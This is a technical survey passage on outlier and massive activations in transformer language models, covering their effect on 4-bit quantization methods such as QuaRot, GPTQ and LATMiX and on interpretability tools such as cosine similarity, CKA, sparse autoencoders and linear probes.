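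Egiazarian and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 4-bit weights and activations. The table gives average accuracy on four tests, where the 16-bit model scored 78.9%:

| Method | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| Hadamard rotation within each block | 70.5% | 74.1% |
| QuaRot | 62.9% | 74.1% |
| SpinQuant | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| SmoothQuant | 70.3% | 75.7% |
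| GPTQ | 70.6% | 75.7% |
| MR-GPTQ | 73.7% | 75.8% |

MR-GPTQ, the team's own method, combines GPTQ with rotation inside each block and better-chosen scales. It clearly helps with MXFP4. With NVFP4, its lead over GPTQ and SmoothQuant is smaller than the variation between runs, about 0.3 points.

Most of QuaRot's loss with MXFP4 comes from two of the tests, with a drop of 12 points on general knowledge and 11 on school mathematics. It lost less than one point on HellaSwag, so a comparison that used only easy commonsense tests could miss most of the loss.

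*Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) found the same problem in other models. With plain rounding in MXFP4, QuaRot raised perplexity from 7.08 to 13.09 on Llama 2 7B, but only from 6.56 to 6.65 on Mistral 7B. Measurements on Llama 3 8B suggest why rotation hurts. Before rotation, about 1% of the sampled activations were larger than 3. Rotation removed nearly all of these but raised the share above 1.5 from 5% to 11%. The paper therefore recommends rotating each block separately.

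In *LATMiX*, Gordon, Dikstein and colleagues (2026) tested eight Llama and Qwen models with MXFP4. With plain rounding, QuaRot lowered average accuracy in all eight, by 1.0 to 5.7 points. With GPTQ, the rotated model did better than the unrotated one in five of the eight cases. GPTQ's adjustments to the weights seem to offset much of the harm from rotation.

Rotating only within blocks has a cost too, because a block with a large outlier can't share it with the others. LATMiX instead learns a transformation x → Ax + v of the whole stream, where A is any invertible matrix and v is a constant vector. Gordon and colleagues derive an upper bound on the rounding error that is proportional to

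‖A⁻¹‖² × (the average over blocks of the squared largest value).

Here ‖A⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which undoing A can stretch a vector. Shrinking the largest values can therefore increase the final error if undoing A magnifies the rounding error.

A matrix that changes lengths does not commute with RMSNorm, so the model transformed by LATMiX is not exactly equivalent to the original. LATMiX trains A and v to keep the quantized model's predictions close to the original's. In Qwen3-8B, the transformation alone had a negligible effect on perplexity, which was 10.25 for the original model and 10.24 after the transformation but before quantization.

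With MXFP4, the better of LATMiX's two versions beat MR-GPTQ in seven of the eight models. The largest gain was in Qwen3-1.7B, from 52.2% to 57.4%. That model is also an exception to the advice to rotate within blocks. Its perplexity was 20.2 with a random Hadamard rotation of the whole vector and 21.3 with rotation within blocks. In Llama 3.2 1B, rotation within blocks gave the lower perplexity, 12.3 compared with 12.9 for the whole vector.

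Another approach is to change which coordinates share a block. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) reorders the coordinates to even out the blocks before rotating within them, and reports better results than MR-GPTQ. The order of the coordinates affects accuracy when each block has its own scale, but not when all coordinates share one scale.

### Sink tokens and ordinary tokens

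When each token has its own scale, an outlier dimension worsens the rounding of every token, while a massive activation directly affects only the token that has it. That token's vector is also easy to round, because almost all of its length lies in a few coordinates.

In Llama 2 7B, rounding the normalized sink token to 4 bits along the native axes gives a squared error of about 1, compared with a squared length of about 4,100. The error rises to about 3 after a Hadamard rotation and about 100 after a uniformly random one. This could partly explain why QuaRot does worse in this model with a random orthogonal matrix than with a Hadamard matrix. Rotating the stream mainly helps the ordinary tokens.

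Errors at a sink token still matter because most later tokens attend to it. Gim and colleagues measured this by quantizing one layer of Llama 2 7B at a time and computing the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of the 16-bit model. In layer 2, sign alignment reduced the divergence from 0.0055 to 0.0021. Only about one token in 2,048 had the extreme neuron, yet the divergence at all the other tokens fell by 64%.

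They suggest that the error spreads through attention in later layers. Results from Llama 2 13B support this explanation. In layer 4, sign alignment reduced the divergence by 36%. In layer 39 of 40, one neuron dominates the affected tokens just as strongly, but sign alignment made no difference, presumably because the error had almost no layers left to spread through.

Handling sink tokens separately can therefore make sense. IntactKV, a 2024 method that Gim and colleagues cite, keeps the keys and values of these tokens at full precision. Storing one token in 2,048 at 16 bits instead of 4 makes the cache only about 0.15% larger.

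A fixed prefix can keep the sink token out of the quantized computation. The keys and values of the first token, such as a beginning-of-sequence marker, do not depend on the text that follows, so an engineer can compute them once at full precision and reuse them for every text. In Llama 2 7B, the first period or line break also has massive activations, so the prefix would have to include one too. A prefix does not reduce outlier dimensions at ordinary tokens.

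### Methods that use the native axes

*LLM.int8()* and SmoothQuant leave the axes alone and exploit the fact that outliers stay on the same coordinates. *LLM.int8()* splits each matrix product into two sums. If aₖ is column k of a reading matrix A and O is the set of outlier coordinates, then

Ax = Σ(k in O) aₖxₖ + Σ(k not in O) aₖxₖ.

The model computes the sum over outlier coordinates in 16 bits and the sum over the rest in 8 bits. At most seven of several thousand coordinates are outliers, so nearly all the work stays in 8 bits. This would fail if every token had different outlier coordinates, because a long text would then need most columns in 16 bits. The drawback is speed. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *CodeQuant2* that such mixed-precision methods make computation and memory access irregular, which current chips handle poorly.

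SmoothQuant keeps all the numbers in the same format. The constant by which it divides coordinate k, and multiplies the matching weight column, is usually

sₖ = (max|xₖ|)^α / (max|aₖ|)^(1−α),

where the first maximum comes from sample texts and α sets how much of the difficulty moves to the weights. Suppose α = 0.5 and one coordinate is 20 times larger than the others, while the weight columns all have similar sizes. After scaling, this coordinate is only √20, or about 4.5, times larger than the others, but its weight column is now also 4.5 times larger.

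SmoothQuant's scaling constants are chosen before the model runs, so the same coordinates must be large in new texts. Its success is therefore evidence that large values align with the native axes. After a random rotation, the coordinates would all have similar maxima and the constants would be nearly equal. *MACaQ* (2026) also depends on this alignment. It scales the coordinates before rotating them within blocks of 32, because the weighting of important coordinates "must happen in the unrotated domain".

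Constant scaling does not suit massive activations. A constant large enough to shrink a value of 2,622 at the sink token would make the same coordinate tiny at every other token and greatly enlarge its weight column.

Other methods rely on the outliers being nearly constant across tokens, not on their alignment with the axes. *MpFA* (2026) reports that certain coordinates of queries and keys stay large across many tokens, and subtracts each coordinate's average over the text before quantizing. Subtracting an average vector works equally well in rotated coordinates, so the method's success shows that the outliers are nearly constant but not that they align with the axes. The constant v in LATMiX plays a similar role.

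Even stable outliers can change in size. Liu, Yin and colleagues measured a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B while it solved school mathematics problems. Over the first 30 generated tokens, the standard deviation of its activations was about 20% higher than without reasoning, and the outlier coordinates later weakened. Scaling constants fitted only to ordinary text could be wrong for this early phase, so the researchers also calibrate on the first tokens of reasoning.

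### Which method to use in 2026

The choice now depends mainly on the number format:

| Format | Best-supported approach |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integers | plain rounding, or SmoothQuant if that loses accuracy |
| 4-bit integers, one scale per token | whole-stream rotation, preferably fitted to the model, with online Hadamard transforms |
| MXFP4 | GPTQ with rotation within blocks, or a learned transformation such as LATMiX |
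| NVFP4 | GPTQ or SmoothQuant without rotation |

Egiazarian and colleagues found that plain rounding to 8-bit integers lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by only 0.2 points. *LLM.int8()* is therefore hard to justify for a model like this, although older models with stronger outliers may still need it. *TORQUE* (2026) applies the basic idea of *LLM.int8()* at lower precision. It divides a fixed number of bits between a few large coordinates, which it can store separately before rotating, and the rest of the vector.

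The recommendation for NVFP4 is the least settled. Gordon and colleagues report that LATMiX also beat the other methods in most of their NVFP4 tests. *FLAMIA* (2026) tested a Hadamard rotation on queries and keys with outlier coordinates. The rotation lowered the cosine similarity between the quantized and exact attention outputs from 0.937 to 0.857 with NVFP4, but raised it from 0.749 to 0.816 with MXFP4. When the same team trained models with and without the rotation, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

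## How outlier coordinates distort similarity scores and interpretability tools

Researchers often study a model by comparing its vectors or splitting them into simpler parts. Most methods for doing this give large numbers more weight, so a few outlier coordinates can determine the result. Some of these distortions depend on the outliers lying along the native axes, while others would be just as strong in a rotated copy of the model.

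### Cosine similarity

The most common measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = Σ uₖvₖ / (|u||v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose two unrelated tokens have vectors with 768 coordinates. In 767 of these, the values are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, but the last coordinate is 50 in both vectors. In the dot product, the products of the ordinary coordinates nearly cancel out, while the outlier contributes 50² = 2,500. Each squared length is about 767 + 2,500 = 3,267, so the cosine is about 2,500/3,267, or 0.77. Without the outlier it would be about 0, give or take 0.04.

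A constant outlier raises all cosines but doesn't change their order. If the ordinary coordinates of two vectors have a cosine of c, the full vectors have a cosine of about 0.77 + 0.23c. An outlier that varies between tokens distorts scores more, because the score then mostly reflects that one coordinate. The cosine of the unrelated vectors is 0.51 if the outlier is 50 at one token and 20 at the other, and 0.34 if it is 20 at both.

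Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured both effects in four models with 768 coordinates and 12 layers. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine. They then removed the largest contributor and checked how well the new cosines explained the variation in the old ones:

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without it |
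|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% |

In BERT's layer 11, a single coordinate therefore almost entirely determines which tokens look similar. In GPT-2, several coordinates together have this effect, and removing three lowered the figure from 82% to 23%. The paper lists identical figures for removing three coordinates and for removing five in every transformer layer, so one set may be a copying error. In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word a fixed vector, no coordinate contributed more than about a tenth of the average cosine.

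Euclidean distance ignores a constant outlier, because subtracting the vectors cancels it, but a varying one can still dominate.

Timkey and van Schijndel call outlier coordinates *rogue dimensions*. Many of them respond mainly to periods or to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens were. For tokens in other positions, the average was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

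### Do representations crowd into a narrow cone?

In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh reported that the vectors of random words in BERT and GPT-2 have high cosine similarity. Researchers call this property *anisotropy* and often describe it as vectors crowding into a narrow cone. In XLNet, the average cosine is 0.98, which corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. Angles this small seem to suggest that the model uses only a small part of the available space.

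The cone exists, but it lies along very few axes. In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 has an average value of 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A token with a typical value at coordinate 667 is therefore within about 7 degrees of that axis. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine similarity. In every layer of all four models, the average similarity computed from the remaining 763 coordinates was at most 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of at least 75 degrees.

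Their conclusion that anisotropy is an artifact of the cosine's sensitivity to outliers goes a little too far, because the angles between the full vectors really are small. These angles would stay small after a rotation, though the cone would then point along a mixture of all the coordinates. The evidence does show that we can infer little from a narrow cone about how much the rest of the vector can represent.

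To test whether the rogue dimensions hide useful information, Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosine similarities with human ratings for 4,577 word pairs. They obtained one vector per word by averaging over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardizing each coordinate improved agreement with the ratings in all layers except BERT's early ones. Earlier studies had found that the last layers matched such ratings poorly and suggested that these layers lose general information about meaning. After standardization, the last layers matched the ratings as well as the middle layers or better.

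Other corrections were less reliable. Subtracting the mean did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still varied far more than the rest. Removing the mean and the top seven principal components failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each value with its rank among the vector's coordinates helped in every layer of every model, but often less than standardization did.

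### Comparing models and layers

The same problem affects comparisons between models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged the token vectors of each word or phrase and found cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any pair, including random ones, because one early token dominated the averages. The researchers therefore left out the first position before comparing models.

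*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a common way to compare models, computes the distances between all pairs of items in each model and then correlates the two lists of distances. The correlation does not change if all distances in one list shift or stretch by the same amount, so an outlier that is constant across items may do little harm, but one that varies between items can dominate both lists.

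*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports anisotropy between 0.491 and 0.997 across 12 models and raises the question of whether cosine-based distances are comparable over such a range. It explains that normalizing these distances linearly does not solve the problem, because this leaves the correlation unchanged.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the models' patterns of variation directly. Let X and Y hold the vectors of two models, with one row per token, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

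CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Suppose each model has 767 coordinates of variance 1 that are unrelated to those of the other model. Each also has one outlier with a standard deviation of 10, and the two outliers rise and fall together, for instance because both respond to periods. With enough tokens, the CKA is

100² / (100² + 767) = 0.93.

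The models share one coordinate out of 768, but the score makes them look nearly the same. Subtracting the mean does not prevent this, because the outlier's variance remains. Massive activations have the same effect if the data include first tokens. For example, a coordinate that is 2,600 at one token in 128 and near zero elsewhere has a standard deviation of about 230.

Outliers can also make similar representations score as less similar. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), subtracting the mean vector raised the measured similarity between representations for all pairs of models.

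CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances also give the same result after any rotation, with or without outliers. A model and a rotated copy of it have a CKA of exactly 1, even though their coordinates generally don't match. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) uses CKA because independently trained models may compute the same thing in different bases. But the same invariance prevents both scores from detecting the small agreement between native axes that de Varda and colleagues found. Removing the outliers makes CKA a better measure of shared geometry, but doesn't fix this.

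### An apparent compression in the middle layers

Several studies have found that a text's vectors seem to become much simpler in the middle layers and then more complex again. They measured this with the *matrix-based entropy* of a matrix X that has one row per token. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of X, the entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

The entropy is zero if all vectors lie along one line. For 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length, it is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits.

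Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that massive activations force the entropy down. The square of the largest singular value, σ₁², is the maximum of |Xv|² over all vectors v of length 1. Choosing v along the first token's vector x₀ gives

σ₁² ≥ |x₀|² + Σ |xᵢ|² cos²θᵢ,

where the sum is over the other tokens and θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀. If the first token's vector is 100 times longer than those of 99 other tokens, p₁ is at least 10,000/10,099, or 99%. By the bound in the paper, the entropy is then at most 0.14 bits. This is true even if the other 99 vectors are all perpendicular, in which case they would have an entropy of 6.6 bits on their own.

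The team measured six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems. The entropy dropped in the layers where the first token's vector became extremely long, and changes in entropy and in that vector's length had an average correlation of −0.9. When the team stopped the first layer's feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B from writing to the first token, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B form their massive activations in several stages, and the compression disappeared completely only when the team blocked every stage.

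Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues believe that the compression is useful. They point out that vectors from the middle layers beat those from early and late layers by 10 to 20% on tasks such as classification and search. However, the low entropy comes almost entirely from one token. The team's measurements show that the other tokens contribute little to σ₁², so the entropy doesn't show that their vectors are compressed. Recomputing the entropy without the first row would test this directly. The Llama 3 8B experiment can't replace that test, because it also removed the sinks and so changed what the other tokens received.

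Massive activations can also distort counts of principal components. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components explained 50 to 90% of the variance in layers with massive activations, while models without large values in the middle layers needed hundreds. Qwen2.5-1.5B had values of about 8,000, but the largest in Llama 3 8B were 30 to 40. Since other teams found massive activations in Llama 3 8B, the study probably didn't measure the start-of-text token, where they mainly occur. Two models can therefore appear to use very different numbers of dimensions just because their massive activations fall on different tokens.

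### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) approximates each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, which researchers hope correspond to meaningful features:

x ≈ m + Σ zⱼdⱼ

m is a constant vector, each dⱼ is a unit vector, and zⱼ is the strength of feature j, which is zero for most features at any token. Training minimizes the squared error, so the longest vectors matter most. If one token in 128 has a vector 100 times longer than the others, that token accounts for almost 99% of the total squared length.

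In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs with at most 64 active features per token on the middle layers of ten models. They found that massive activations put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component.

This makes the usual measure of quality, the share of variance that the SAE explains, hard to interpret. Let w be the share of variance along the main direction, U₁ the unexplained fraction there, and U₂ the unexplained fraction in all other directions. The total unexplained fraction is

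U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂.

The SAEs reproduced the main direction almost perfectly, so U₁ is close to zero and U₂ is about U/(1 − w). In Qwen2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

Massive activations also affect which features seem important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, and they counted a feature as reproducible if another training run produced a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features were not reproducible, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

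An SAE can build the same long vector in many ways. Suppose a token has the value 100 along the main direction and 0 along a second one. A single feature along (1, 0) can reproduce it with a strength of 100. Two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can reproduce it equally well with a strength of 83.3 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Setting the first of these two features to zero changes the reconstruction to (50, −66.7). The error of 66.7 is along the second direction, where the model's values are usually small, so the feature appears very important.

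Two tests support this explanation. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important feature that lies outside the main direction, and this still caused 88 to 100% of the damage. They also added a small penalty on the total strength of the active features, which favors the first solution in the example because its strengths add up to 100 instead of 167. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run from 6% to 95% and barely changed the reconstruction error.

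Their main remedy is to remove the main direction from the vectors before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the main direction, by a third in Qwen2.5 7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Even with this correction, only 44–68% of all features recurred. Massive activations therefore explain why the top-ranked features were so unstable, but not why about half of all features differ between runs.

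This problem affects some published SAEs more than others. Delisle and Tan calculated how many times larger the unexplained fraction becomes when they leave out the main direction. The median was about 1.0 for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which rescale every vector to the same length, and 2.1 for Google's Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it was 99, but the ratio in the early and middle layers fell to about 1.03 when they excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors. Qwen Scope's developers had excluded such tokens from training, so they were not a fair test of the SAEs' quality.

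These effects don't require the main direction to lie along a native axis. A rotated copy of the model would have vectors just as long, and its SAEs could combine features in the same ways.

### Steering with selected features

*Steering* means changing a model's internal vectors to produce a particular behavior. Delisle and Tan tested whether a better ranking of SAE features also helps with steering. They chose five of the top 50 features and changed their strengths to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject changed. They counted a result as a success only if the model also kept its original verb when a noun other than the subject changed.

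| Model | Original ranking | Ranking without features near the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% |

In Gemma-2-2B, where the main direction is less dominant, the success rate was 64 to 65% with either ranking. The correction clearly matters, but the low rates in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 7B suggest that feature choice was not the only obstacle. The experiment also doesn't apply directly to steering vectors that researchers obtain without an SAE, such as the difference between the average vectors of two sets of texts.

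### Linear probes

A *linear probe* predicts a property, such as the grammatical number of a word, from a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates. Researchers often add a penalty on the squared weights, called regularization, to keep the probe from fitting noise. Suppose an ordinary coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and an outlier with a standard deviation of 20 predict the property equally well. To have the same effect on the output, the ordinary coordinate needs a weight of 1 and the outlier only 0.05. The penalty is then 400 times smaller for the outlier, so the probe will rely on it much more.

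Unequal scales also slow down training. The curvature of the loss is 400 times greater along the outlier's weight, so a learning rate low enough for that weight may be far too low for the weights on ordinary coordinates.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) standardized all activations before training its probes, partly because differences in scale could make comparisons between layers unreliable. It notes that standardization does not change whether a probe can separate two classes, because the probe can undo it by adjusting its weights and bias. With regularization, however, standardization can change which probe the training selects.

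Probes can be robust if researchers choose their inputs well. For each of four text-classification tasks, Delisle and Tan trained probes on the 20 SAE features that carried the most information about the task. Removing the main direction before training the SAE changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. They selected features by their relation to the task rather than their effect on the model's loss, which probably excluded most of the unstable ones.

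### Single coordinates

A coordinate's size is a poor guide to what it does, which can mislead researchers who look for meaning in individual coordinates and notice the largest ones first. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, and found that the ones that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predicted words. In larger and newer models, however, Macocco and colleagues found last-layer outliers that push predictions strongly toward common words. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a large coordinate is important or a nuisance without testing it.

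Researchers who find a coordinate that responds to some linguistic property also need to compare it with random directions. If the stream represents number agreement, for example, many random mixtures of coordinates will respond to agreement to some extent. De Varda and colleagues point out that if the native axes were arbitrary, studying single coordinates would reveal no more than studying random directions.

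### Dropping the first token

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token, as de Varda and colleagues did in their matching experiments. Delisle and Tan measured how much this reduces the share of variance along the main direction:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
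| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first position solves the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual BOS marker, but hardly helps in Pythia and Qwen, where other tokens also have massive activations. It also had little effect in Gemma until special tokens were excluded too, probably because the software padded short texts on the left, which moved the BOS marker away from the first position. With longer texts, dropping the first position made no difference at all, as expected if that position held only padding. Excluding tokens by the norm of their vectors avoids both problems.

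Leaving tokens out of a measurement does little harm, but an SAE trained without them may reconstruct them badly. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without tokens whose vectors were more than ten times the median length, then replaced the model's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions. In GPT-2, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE, because the new SAE could not reproduce the long vectors missing from its training data. On ordinary tokens, it was slightly more accurate than the standard SAE in GPT-2 but less accurate in Qwen2.5 7B. An experimenter could avoid much of the added loss by replacing only the shorter vectors.

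### Centering, standardizing and removing coordinates

Centering, or subtracting the mean vector, can improve an overall score for the wrong reason. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examined how faithfully a language model represents 169 demographic groups, such as combinations of age and political party. Centering raised the overall correlation in layer 17 from 0.185 to 0.301, but the correlation fell within each of the three types of group that the researchers checked, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. Centering had only made the different types more comparable with one another, so the researchers decided against it.

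Standardizing each coordinate also removes unequal variances, but it gives coordinates that carry mostly noise the same weight as informative ones. The means and standard deviations depend on the sample of text, and massive activations can distort them. If a coordinate is 2,600 at one token in 128, its standard deviation is about 230. Standardization then shrinks an ordinary variation of 0.5 to 0.002, which effectively removes the coordinate at all other tokens. First tokens and other spikes therefore need to be excluded before the standard deviations are computed.

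*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) also warns that after standardization, cosines gather near zero and become hard to tell apart. With 768 independent coordinates, the cosines of unrelated vectors have a standard deviation of only 0.036, so a pair with a cosine as low as 0.2 would still stand out clearly. The concentration near zero is a problem mainly when related pairs score barely higher than unrelated ones.

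Removing individual coordinates is more selective, but the coordinates to remove differ between models, layers and even training runs. Removing them also discards whatever they represent, such as the preference for common words that Macocco and colleagues found. Researchers should remove the coordinates only from the vectors they analyze, since removing them inside the model can ruin its predictions.

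In a simulation of a model's layers, holding outlier dimensions constant can work better than deleting them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) predicts how average representations change from layer to layer. A small relative error in an outlier dimension changes the scale that normalization applies, which disturbs every other coordinate at the next step. The researchers therefore held these dimensions at their average values over a text collection, which they describe as a modest correction.

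Ranking coordinates requires no statistics from other tokens, but it discards the size of differences between ordinary coordinates as well as the size of the outliers. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) argues that the choice between cosine and rank metrics should depend on how anisotropic the vectors are.

### Repeating an analysis after a random rotation

A random rotation can test whether a result depends on the native axes, but not whether outliers have distorted a rotation-invariant score. The two unrelated vectors in the opening example have a cosine of 0.77 before and after any rotation, so a score can stay the same under rotation and still be misleading. The same applies to Euclidean distance, linear CKA and matrix-based entropy.

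Rotating the basis changes rank correlation. Consider two 768-dimensional vectors that share a value of 50 in one native coordinate and are otherwise unrelated, with the other values typically around 1 in size. In the native basis, the shared value is the highest rank in both vectors and adds only about 0.004 to their rank correlation, which stays near zero. A random rotation spreads the shared value over all 768 coordinates, with a typical size of 50/√768, or 1.8. The unrelated parts still have a typical size of 1, so the rank correlation rises to about 0.75. Using ranks therefore reduces the effect of outliers only because the outliers lie along native axes. Standardizing and removing single coordinates also depend on this alignment, while subtracting the mean or removing a principal component works in any basis.

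The change from 0 to 0.75 proves that the native basis differs from a typical random one. But the other 767 coordinates in this example are noise, so the change doesn't show that ordinary coordinates carry meaning. It also doesn't explain why the outlier lies along an axis or show that the model needs its native axes.

If a score that depends on the choice of axes stays the same after rotation, the original axes may still be special in a way the score doesn't measure. A single rotation may also be unusual by chance, so a fair test compares the score in the original axes with the scores from many rotations.

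Researchers can test whether ordinary coordinates contribute by dropping the spiking tokens and standardizing the coordinates before rotating. In the example, this would remove the constant 50, and the rank correlation would be near zero in every basis. Another test is to rotate only the ordinary coordinates. If the score still changed, the outlier coordinates alone could not be responsible.
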